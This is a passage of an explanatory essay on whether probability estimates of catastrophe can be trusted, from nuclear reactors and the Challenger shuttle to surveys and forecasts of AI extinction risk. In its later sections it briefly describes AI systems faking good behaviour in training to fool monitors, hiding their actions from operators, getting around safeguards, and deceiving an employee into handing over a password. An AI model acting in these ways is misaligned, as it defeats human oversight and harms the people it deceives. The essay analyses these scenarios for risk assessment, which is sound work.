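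Siu and colleagues report that recent estimates of the annual chance of core damage at individual American plants ranged from 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000, with a median of about 5 in 100,000. They put the chance of core damage at one or more plants nationwide at about 0.5% a year, or 5% over ten years if nothing changed.

The median is a sixth of the 3 in 10,000 that the staff got from the accident record. After Fukushima, critics complained that the models were too optimistic, and the staff replied, correctly, that owners had improved their plants since Three Mile Island. But one accident isn't enough to tell whether the models or the critics are right, because the median is well inside the 90% range from the accident record.

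The models have had gaps. An early federal study of reactor risk gave fires only cursory treatment, and analysts developed detailed fire models only after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. Published ranges usually don't account for sabotage or for errors in the model itself. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, objected in an older critique that the calculations ignored used fuel in storage pools and that the NRC set no minimum standards for the calculations. The agency has since endorsed industry standards, which at least partly answers the second objection.

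The NRC tries not to rely too heavily on any single result. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Reactor Risk*, the assessments complement its older practice of requiring several independent barriers and safety systems. The agency also looks at how much a proposed change would alter a plant's estimate. If an error affects the estimates before and after the change equally, it largely cancels out, so the difference is more trustworthy than either estimate.

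An estimate built from a chain of probabilities is only as reliable as the probabilities in it. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 estimates of catastrophic risks and found a disagreement about the risk from experiments that could make influenza more dangerous. Researchers on both sides used the same chain, in which someone catches the virus in a laboratory and it then escapes into the population, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. They had no equivalent of the NRC's pump records, so each side had to choose its inputs from little evidence.

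### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, wondered whether an explosion could burn the whole atmosphere. Its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that fusion might release enough heat to make more nuclei fuse.

Three of them, Emil Konopinski and two colleagues, wrote up a calculation in 1946, the year after the first test. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a region of hot air with the energy the region would lose as radiation. When unsure, they assumed the more dangerous case. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that the losses "always overcompensate the gains". The margin shrank at extreme temperatures, but the bombs they were considering could not reach those temperatures.

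The calculation gives a reason to think the reaction would die out, but it doesn't give a probability. The scientists also mentioned a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way and called further work highly desirable.

The famous number comes from a 1959 magazine interview. The novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a senior Manhattan Project physicist, had decided to stop the test if the chance of catastrophe exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced it. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which is one-ninth as large.

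Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical physicists, insisted that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance at all. When Kent asked about it through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested instead that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Compton seems never to have corrected the interview, which Kent takes as a sign that he did give the figure. If so, three in a million is evidence of how much risk Compton was willing to accept rather than of the actual risk.

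### The collider and the Moon

In 1999 a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, an Energy Department laboratory on Long Island, was going to smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Some members of the public feared that the collisions might make a black hole, or disturb empty space so violently that it collapsed into a different state. They also feared a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself, and eventually the whole planet. The laboratory asked four physicists to investigate.

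Nobody had ever seen such a disaster, so *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, based its estimate on harmless collisions. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting each other and everything else for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, and space has not collapsed. The collider would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in its lifetime. Dividing the collider's total by the cosmic-ray total gives an upper limit of about 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance of triggering a collapse.

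For strangelets, the physicists turned to the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it. It has survived about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei and iron on its surface. This evidence is weaker because a strangelet made on the Moon would be moving fast and might break up, whereas the collider could make one almost at rest. According to Kent, the physicists' limits on the risk over ten years of operation ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on their assumptions about such details. Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* also examines ways strangelets could evade the limits altogether.

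A limit of this kind means that a higher risk would probably have left traces by now. It is not an estimate of the true risk, which could be far lower or zero. But 1 in 100,000 isn't reassuring by itself. Kent multiplied it by six billion people and got 60,000 expected deaths. In their first draft, the physicists had said that even weaker limits, one of them about 1 in 10,000, left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticized such remarks, they removed them and wrote that they were not trying to decide what limit would be acceptable.

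They also said that the safety case didn't depend on the Moon. They argued that a strangelet could do harm only if four unlikely things were all true, and that well-established physics counted against each of them. This is a reasonable defense, but it relies on confidence in a theory instead of giving a number. Kent understood that the government had authorized the experiments based partly on the first draft, and he knew of no attempt to seek new approval after the changes.

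### When the calculation may be wrong

Suppose a careful report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a reader shouldn't adopt that figure, because it holds only if the report contains no serious mistake. They write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

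The report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does, the last part of the formula is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

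The true rate of flaws may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals. Even scientists who know the stakes make serious errors. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

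Part of the collider's safety case also had a flaw. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to notice if a collision had destroyed the planet. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the machine had been running for five years. Their corrected limit on the risk was still tiny, less than one in a trillion a year, but it also depends on a long argument.

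If an estimate is around 40%, a mistake in it could just as well mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, and it can be too low by far more. The possibility of a mistake therefore hardly affects NASA's 3.1% for the asteroid, but it makes the collider's 2 × 10⁻³⁶ impossible to take literally.

The formula's weakness is P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to give it, and their one in a thousand is only an illustration. The Brookhaven physicists would say that a flaw in the cosmic-ray argument would not make strangelets any more likely, because the theoretical case would still stand. Ord and colleagues partly agree, and they recommend using several independent arguments because the safety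 case would then fail only if all of them did.

### The space shuttle's two numbers

The shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely they had thought the loss of a shuttle was on any given flight. Working engineers said about 1 in 100, while managers said about 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expect to lose one.

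*Challenger* was lost on the program's 25th flight. The 24 successful flights before it were too few to support the managers' figure, since even with a 1 in 25 risk on each flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been about 38%. Earlier rocket launches were a better guide. A safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 of them and found that about 1 in 25 had failed. Allowing for better technology and special care, he thought a failure rate slightly under 1 in 100 might be achievable.

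NASA retired the shuttle in 2011 after losing two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate of about 1 in 68. The chance of losing at least two in that many flights is about 39% under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, and less than one in a million under the managers' estimate.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by the philosopher Huw Price, points out that the engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that officials often have to work with rough expert judgments. The engineers' judgment was rough, but they had seen parts crack and seals burn. According to Feynman, NASA's managers argued that because the shuttle carried people, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They seem to have confused how safe the shuttle needed to be with how safe it was.

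### Attackers who change their plans

The Department of Homeland Security, which later became responsible for the estimates under the GCRMA, had already tried to quantify a threat that comes from people. In 2006 it completed a bioterrorism risk assessment covering 28 disease agents. Like reactor engineers, the analysts used an event tree. Its 17 steps ran from the terrorists' choice of a pathogen, through making and releasing it, to the number of people harmed.

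The National Research Council, an arm of the National Academies that advises the government, severely criticized the assessment in a 2008 review. Its committee recommended that the department not base decisions on the results until it had corrected the problems. The main problem was that the analysts had treated terrorists' choices as chance events with fixed probabilities, like the failure of a pump.

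Suppose, again with invented figures, that terrorists would use anthrax in 60% of attacks and plague in 40%, and that both do equal harm. The government then buys enough vaccine to make anthrax useless as a weapon. If the probabilities stay fixed, the expected harm falls by 60%. But terrorists who hear about the vaccine can switch to plague, and the expected harm may hardly fall. Unlike a failing pump, an attacker looks for a plant's weakest part, so the committee wanted the department to model terrorists as people who observe the country's defenses and choose the attack that suits them best.

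The committee also criticized the department for scaling the risks to compare the pathogens with each other, which made it hard to tell whether the overall danger was large or small. An official could use the assessment to decide which diseases deserved more attention, but not how much money to spend on bioterrorism defense as a whole.

Analysts who favor event trees can reply that they could revise the probabilities whenever the defenses change, and that modeling a calculating terrorist also requires guesses about what terrorists want and know. Both points are sound. The department had laboratory data on the pathogens and models of how diseases spread, so it could put reasonable numbers on the later steps. The first steps depended on terrorists' intentions, so it had to ask intelligence experts for their judgment.

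## Why a probability of AI extinction is hard to defend

The 2006 bioterrorism assessment at least had laboratory data for its later steps, but an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction would depend on judgment at almost every step. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not use such estimates at all.

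Narayanan and Kapoor argue that officials who restrict what people may do, for example by stopping a company from releasing a model for anyone to download, owe those people a reason. In their view, an expert's estimate of a 10% risk is a good reason only if the expert can explain the figure. The expert could do so by counting similar past cases, deriving the figure from a reliable theory, or pointing to a good record of earlier forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these works for AI extinction. They don't object to private forecasts, or to forecasts of nearer events such as benchmark scores and lost jobs.

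### No past cases to count

An insurer estimates how likely a driver is to crash by looking at similar drivers, perhaps those in the same city. Forecasters call such a group a reference class. The choice of group affects the estimate, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that for car accidents it might change it by only 20% or so, which insurers can tolerate. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed using the extinctions of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people at once. None of these helps much with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent system and whether people would lose control of it.

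Theory doesn't help much either. Astronomers can estimate how often very large asteroid impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed, because size and frequency follow a regular pattern. Nobody knows of a similar pattern linking small AI failures, such as a chatbot breaking a rule, to catastrophic ones, such as an AI system taking over a country. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain. Even if they are right, their estimates don't show whether people could control such a system.

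The blogger Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that people estimate the chances of unprecedented events all the time. An engineer who calls a Mars landing by 2050 "very unlikely" has already made an estimate, and "5%" would be clearer, because "very unlikely" also describes humans reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then. For AI, Alexander starts with a low number because no technology has destroyed the world so far. He then raises it because he considers AI more likely to do so than a harmless invention such as a new way of cracking walnuts.

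Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that one-off events can have probabilities, but they object that there is too little evidence to determine the probability of AI extinction. Alexander's method doesn't solve that problem, because its result depends almost entirely on how far one raises the starting number. In most sciences, data soon outweigh the starting assumption, but Beard and colleagues point out that the assumption matters far more for existential risks, where data are scarce.

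The "doomsday argument", for example, estimates how long humanity will last from little more than our own position in human history. One version gives less than a 2.5% chance that humanity will die out within the next 5,100 years. Another gives a 20% chance that it will die out within the next century. People can still make estimates without past cases to draw on, but two careful people can start with very different estimates and find nothing to bring them closer together.

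### What AI researchers answered in 2023

Many of the percentages in public debate come from a survey that is now three years old. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a fall 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences. Each researcher received one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

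| What the question asked about | People who answered | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causing it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

News reports often quote the mean of 14.4% and the median of 5% from the last row. The mean is much higher because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. In the largest group, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to a reanalysis in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

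The answers are also hard to reconcile. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. But the researchers who got the narrower question gave a median twice as high as the median for the broader one. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that when wording affects answers this much, even the averages may not be accurate.

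Only 15% of the researchers contacted for the survey took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined. He thought they assumed a "doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many skeptics also declined, the results would be too high.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers this criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of the people who started the survey finished it. The median answer was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of very advanced AI. This is good evidence that the 5% median didn't result from worried people being more likely to take part, but it isn't evidence that the estimate is accurate.

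AI researchers know a lot about AI, but they are not trained forecasters. In a similar survey in 2022, the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved to 2047. Forecasts that shift so far in a year are not very reliable, and researchers who misjudge the speed of progress could also overestimate or underestimate the danger. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

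The number also depends on who is asked. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's median answer to an adapted version of the first question was in the 40–60% range, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most, so the result is weak evidence about the risk, but it shows how easily an agency could get a high or low figure by choosing whom to ask.

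### Specialists and superforecasters

People answering a survey have little reason to think hard or to listen to anyone who disagrees. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to correct this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts, explained their reasoning, and could earn money by persuading others.

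By the end, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about one-eighth as much. Members of each group also disagreed with one another. A quarter of the AI specialists answered 12% or more, and another quarter answered 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters answered 1% or less.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. They think participants may have been looking for evidence that supported what they already believed, especially on long-run questions, where they would not soon be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. That pattern fits this explanation, but it would also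 fit a sincere belief that the danger will come later, when AI is more capable.

More recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's estimates for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years.

| By the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
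|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are median answers. In the slow scenario, AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or exceeds the best people at mental and physical work. The 10% is not an update of the 3% from 2022, because it assumes rapid progress and covers a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, which is much more likely than extinction.

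Experts disagree too widely for most of them to accept a single figure, but an agency could still publish an official range. It could report that the typical answer ran from 0.4% among superforecasters to 5% or 10% among AI researchers, and that the answer depended on how the question was worded. Readers would learn that few groups of informed people put the risk at zero, but not which group to believe.

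Better procedures might narrow the range a little. Beard and colleagues recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks over three rounds. The study shows that a large panel can assess AI risks systematically, but many of those risks concern harms within five years, about which experts have much more evidence than about extinction.

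### Whether anyone can score the forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past records can't show which forecaster to trust about rare events, such as when one puts the risk of AI extinction at 1% and another at one in a million. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Someone who inflates every tiny risk to 1% could therefore keep an excellent record.

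Those numbers are so large partly because of how the test is set up. The two forecasters in it answer different questions, and only about one question in a hundred concerns an event with a true probability below 1%. If both answered the same questions, all about events that rare, about a thousand would be enough under the first rule. Catching a forecaster who never goes below 1 in 10,000 would take about 100,000 questions on even rarer events. A research institute could realistically ask a thousand questions, but they would have to be about things like bank failures and storms, and someone who is good at forecasting those may not be good at judging AI.

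By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both the specialists and the superforecasters had underestimated AI. AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the specialists had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks and contests, the specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

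Across all the subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants was neither clearly more nor clearly less worried than the rest. The more optimistic group had underestimated AI more, but that does not show that the specialists are right about extinction. The scores therefore support Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion, even though their thought experiment overstates the difficulty.

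For its distant questions, the tournament instead rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. Researchers have found that this can work as well as ordinary scoring, for instance on the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that once the results are public, future forecasters will start from the published medians and barely adjust them, so their answers will agree more closely even if no one has learned anything.

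In November 2026, Kauk put the first question from the 2023 survey to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating what people have written, so an official who asked several chatbots for the risk would get similar answers even though researchers disagree widely.

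### Different events under the name of doom

People who give a percentage in public are often answering different questions. The table shows what each person's percentage refers to. The figures for Hinton, Hubinger and Musk, and Dario Amodei's 25%, are from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, published during the September 2026 uproar. The figures for Marcus Williams and Geoffrey Irving are from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio and an earlier statement by Amodei.

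| Person | Figure | Event | Time span or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Human extinction | None given |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Dario Amodei, earlier | 10–25% | Something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | None given |
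| Yoshua Bengio, in 2023 | 20% | It "turns out catastrophic" | None given |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | None given |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | Up to 20% | Not clearly defined | None given |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Human extinction | Within ten years |

Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's 10% are estimates for different events. Amodei's is the chance of things going really badly, which would include a war or a collapse that billions of people survive, while Hubinger's is the chance that everyone dies within a decade. Amodei could easily put extinction alone below 10%. Williams's 70% assumes that governments and companies do nothing, so it doesn't show what Williams thinks will happen.

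Longer lists of estimates make this worse because they omit the event each estimate refers to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes one that runs from below 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety. Averaging such a list would not give the probability of any particular event.

Surveys have the same problem even when every respondent reads the same question. AI Impacts concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction rather than disempowerment, and that the share for extinction may be low. An agency therefore couldn't report the 5% as an estimate of existential risk in the narrow legal sense.

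The easiest objection to deal with is that people giving estimates may have different events or dates in mind. An agency can ask everyone about the same event and date, as the Forecasting Research Institute does. It would still have to choose an event, and people who fear a permanent loss of control would object if it chose extinction. It could ask about both and publish two figures.

### A forecast that changes what people do

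An official estimate of the risk from AI could change what companies and governments do, and so change the risk, whereas the odds NASA publishes for an asteroid don't affect the asteroid. Beard and colleagues note that taking an existential threat more seriously may lead to greater efforts against it. Most estimates assume "business as usual", meaning that people keep working to reduce the risk about as much as they do now. The researchers suspect that this assumption usually makes estimates too high, because it leaves out what people might invent or agree on later.

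Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency puts the risk at 10% by 2050 under current policy. Congress is alarmed and requires testing, which lowers the risk to 3%. The 10% wasn't wrong, since it assumed the old policy, but nobody will be able to check it. Publishing a figure could also increase the risk, because a rival government might take it as proof that AI is becoming immensely powerful and decide to build such AI faster.

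A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that it is also hard to define what the risk would be if people did nothing about it. Analysts can calculate an asteroid's path if no one intervenes, and for climate change they can at least compare a world that cuts emissions with one that doesn't. AI has no comparable baseline, because it wouldn't exist if people did nothing. Companies also work on controlling their systems just to make products that customers want, so it is hard to separate safety work from ordinary development.

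A sensible response is to publish a conditional estimate for each policy instead of a single forecast. Climate scientists already do this for different levels of emissions. Conditional estimates would also be more useful to Congress, which needs to know how much a law would reduce the risk.

The institute's two scenarios are a step in this direction, but they describe the speed of AI progress, not a policy, so the gap between 2% and 10% doesn't measure what a law to slow AI would achieve. Progress might be slow because the science turned out to be hard or because governments had agreed on limits, and the danger could differ between the two cases. For each policy, the experts would also have to judge whether companies and other countries would comply.

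### Judging very small probabilities

People are bad at telling small probabilities apart. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly a factor of a million depending on how the question was asked. The lower estimates came from a group that had first seen examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X".

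If the same thing happened to AI researchers, their answer of 5% might reflect a belief that the risk is tiny. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely. A researcher who believed the risk was one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject have had time to compare AI with other unlikely dangers, yet their numbers are similar to the rest or somewhat higher. This is a reasonable defense of the median, but it is weaker for the lowest answers, since 0% or 1% could stand for almost any small number.

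Officials who read the estimates also have trouble telling small probabilities apart. Risks of 1% and 0.01% both sound small, but in a population of eight billion they mean 80 million and 800,000 expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Lina Khan considered her 15% estimate optimistic, and say they would use that word only for an estimate about a thousand times lower. They fear that experts express vague worries as precise numbers, which politicians then interpret just as vaguely.

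Narayanan and Kapoor also think the errors mostly make the forecasts too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. One common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts 0% on something that then happens, which encourages forecasters to choose the high end of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that there are also reasons why forecasts might be too low, but they leave these aside because they think the people who want to restrict others have to prove their case.

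### Whether refusing to give a number implies one

Forecasters reply that governments make a judgment about the risk even if they don't state it. Grace writes in the *FAQ* that policy decisions "are big bets on guesses about the future, implicitly". A government that lets companies release their most powerful models untested is betting that the danger is small, or that testing wouldn't help. If officials must guess anyway, they may do better to ask many well-informed people than to rely on their own assumptions.

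*Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) gives a more formal version of this argument. Suppose someone believes the chance of rain tomorrow is between 10% and 80%, and refuses to be more exact. A friend offers a bet that wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. At an 80% chance of rain, this bet would lose $5 on average, so the person may turn it down. The friend then offers the reverse, a bet that wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. At a 10% chance of rain, this second bet would lose $7.50 on average, so the person may turn it down too.

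Taking both bets would have made $5 whether or not it rained. Anyone with a single probability for rain, whatever it was, would have accepted at least one of them. Elga concludes that people who refuse to give an exact probability must supply a rule for making decisions without one, and doubts that a good rule exists.

Other philosophers disagree. James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, thinks that a range of probabilities is "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Chandler disputes Elga's argument in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* offers the kind of rule Elga demands. The bets also seem less troubling if the person knows from the start that both are coming, because they can then easily see that taking both is best.

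Even if Elga is right, the argument doesn't justify an official number. It applies to a single person who makes choices, whereas a government consists of many people with different beliefs, who can agree to test models without agreeing on the odds of extinction. A decision also reveals only a rough limit on what officials believe. Officials who reject a testing law may think that the risk is tiny, that the tests don't work, or that the cost would fall on the wrong people.

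The forecasters' reply is most effective against Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice. They tell governments not to restrict AI development and say that restrictions are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk), which is also a judgment about the probability of an unprecedented event. Another reader commented on their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they are only comparing two policies, which is easier than giving the risk a number. But the comparison still requires a theory of how AI could cause extinction, and they say that no such theory is reliable enough to use.

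### Four safeguards multiplied together

One way to make an estimate easier to explain is to break it into parts. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, do this by asking how humanity might survive. They describe four ways:

- scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful;
- humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity;
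- some AI systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity survives if any one of the four safeguards works, so the probability of extinction is the probability that all four fail. A simple version of the calculation assumes that each safeguard is equally likely to fail.

| Chance that each safeguard fails | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01% |
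| 0.5 | About 6% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) |
| 0.7 | About 24% |
| 0.9 | About 66% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) |

Someone who gives each of the four safeguards a 50% chance of failing gets a 6% probability of extinction, while someone who is pessimistic about all four gets 66%, more than ten times as much. Reasonable people can hold either view of a single safeguard, such as whether the world's governments would ever agree on a ban and keep to it. When they disagree in the same direction about all four, multiplying the probabilities turns moderate differences into a huge one.

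Cappelen and colleagues use this approach to argue that optimists must be very confident. To get the risk down to 1% with four equal safeguards, someone would have to believe that each fails only about 32% of the time, and to reach one in a million, only about 3% of the time. But an optimist who is 99.9% sure that science will never produce such powerful AI can put the risk at 0.1% or less without trusting the other three safeguards. Recent progress has made that harder to believe than it was a few years ago, but it doesn't settle whether such AI will ever be built, because the philosophers look ahead thousands of years.

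The multiplication is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. The last probability must therefore reflect how often people would catch a dangerous system in a world where powerful AI exists and has destructive goals. A system that learned to fake good behavior in training might also fool the people who monitor it later. If the last safeguard then always failed, the coin-toss answer would double to 12.5%. Someone who judged each safeguard separately and then multiplied would miss this link between failures.

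The result also depends on how someone divides up the problem. Adding a fifth safeguard to the list, one that fails half the time, would cut the 6% to 3%, even though nothing in the world has changed. A skeptic could list ten things that must all go wrong before AI destroys humanity, give each a 50% chance, and arrive at 0.1%, and there is no way to tell from the arithmetic which list is better.

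The probability also depends on how doom is defined. Cappelen and colleagues define it to include extinction, a drastic fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a world where AI holds political power and leaves people fairly free in private life. Their figures would therefore be too high for extinction alone and too low for those who regard AI rule itself as doom.

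A disagreement is still easier to discuss with this method than by comparing 6% with 66%. Two officials who work through the four safeguards might find that nearly all of their disagreement is about whether people could catch a deceptive system. They could then look for evidence on that question, some of which could come from tests of existing models.

### Reactor methods applied to AI

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) go further and adapt the method engineers use to assess the risks of nuclear reactors. They work at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a research group, and have turned their proposal into a workbook for AI developers, outside evaluators and regulators.

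The assessors first list what the AI system can do, what it knows and what tools or access it has. They use the list to search for hazards, including ones that nobody has been talking about, and then trace how each hazard could harm society. For example, a model that writes convincing messages and has access to email might trick an employee into revealing a password, which might give access to the controls of a power grid. The assessors then estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and write down their evidence and assumptions. The workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

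The estimates are probability bands that typically cover one order of magnitude, so an assessor might put a harm between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 without choosing a point in between. This avoids the false precision of a figure like 0.4%, but the uncertainty grows when one event depends on another. If a path to harm has three steps, each with a chance of between 1% and 10%, the whole path has a chance of between one in a million and one in a thousand. If one assessor chose the next band up from another's at every step, their final estimates would also differ by a factor of a thousand.

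Reactor engineers can narrow such ranges because they know how often pumps and generators fail. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that this doesn't work for AI because nobody can divide a modern model into parts with known failure rates, and its behavior can change with a new release or further training. A model may also fail in ways its designers never thought of, including by getting around safeguards, which a pump doesn't do. The researchers compare the task to assessing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while it runs.

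The workbook therefore leaves the hardest decisions to its assessors: which hazards to include, which band fits a disaster that has never happened, and whether two failures might share a cause. Reference examples can make their judgments more consistent, but the assessors could still all be wrong in the same way. The aggregated result can also look more solid than the guesses behind it, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

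The workbook is also meant for assessing a particular AI system. An estimate of the chance that AI of any kind causes extinction by 2100 would have to cover models that nobody has designed yet, so their abilities can't be listed in a workbook. The companies and governments that build those models may not share their data.

For an existing model, the method could help an agency such as CAISI decide what to test. If the assessors are fairly sure that a model can write a convincing message but have no idea whether it would hide its actions from its operators, testers can start with the second question. The agency could also compare a new model's report card with the previous version's. Mistakes that affected both would largely cancel out, as with changes to a nuclear plant, so the comparison could show whether the new model was more dangerous even if neither total was right.

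## Deciding without an agreed probability

Congress can't learn how likely extinction is from an evaluation of one AI model, but officials have to make decisions about AI anyway. Other parts of the government regularly make decisions without a reliable probability. For example, intelligence analysts grade likelihood in words, and regulators can calculate how large a rule's benefits would have to be to justify its cost.

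### Seven phrases and a separate rating

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires intelligence analysts to use each likelihood term, such as "probably" or "unlikely", for a set range of probabilities.

| Phrase | Alternative | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
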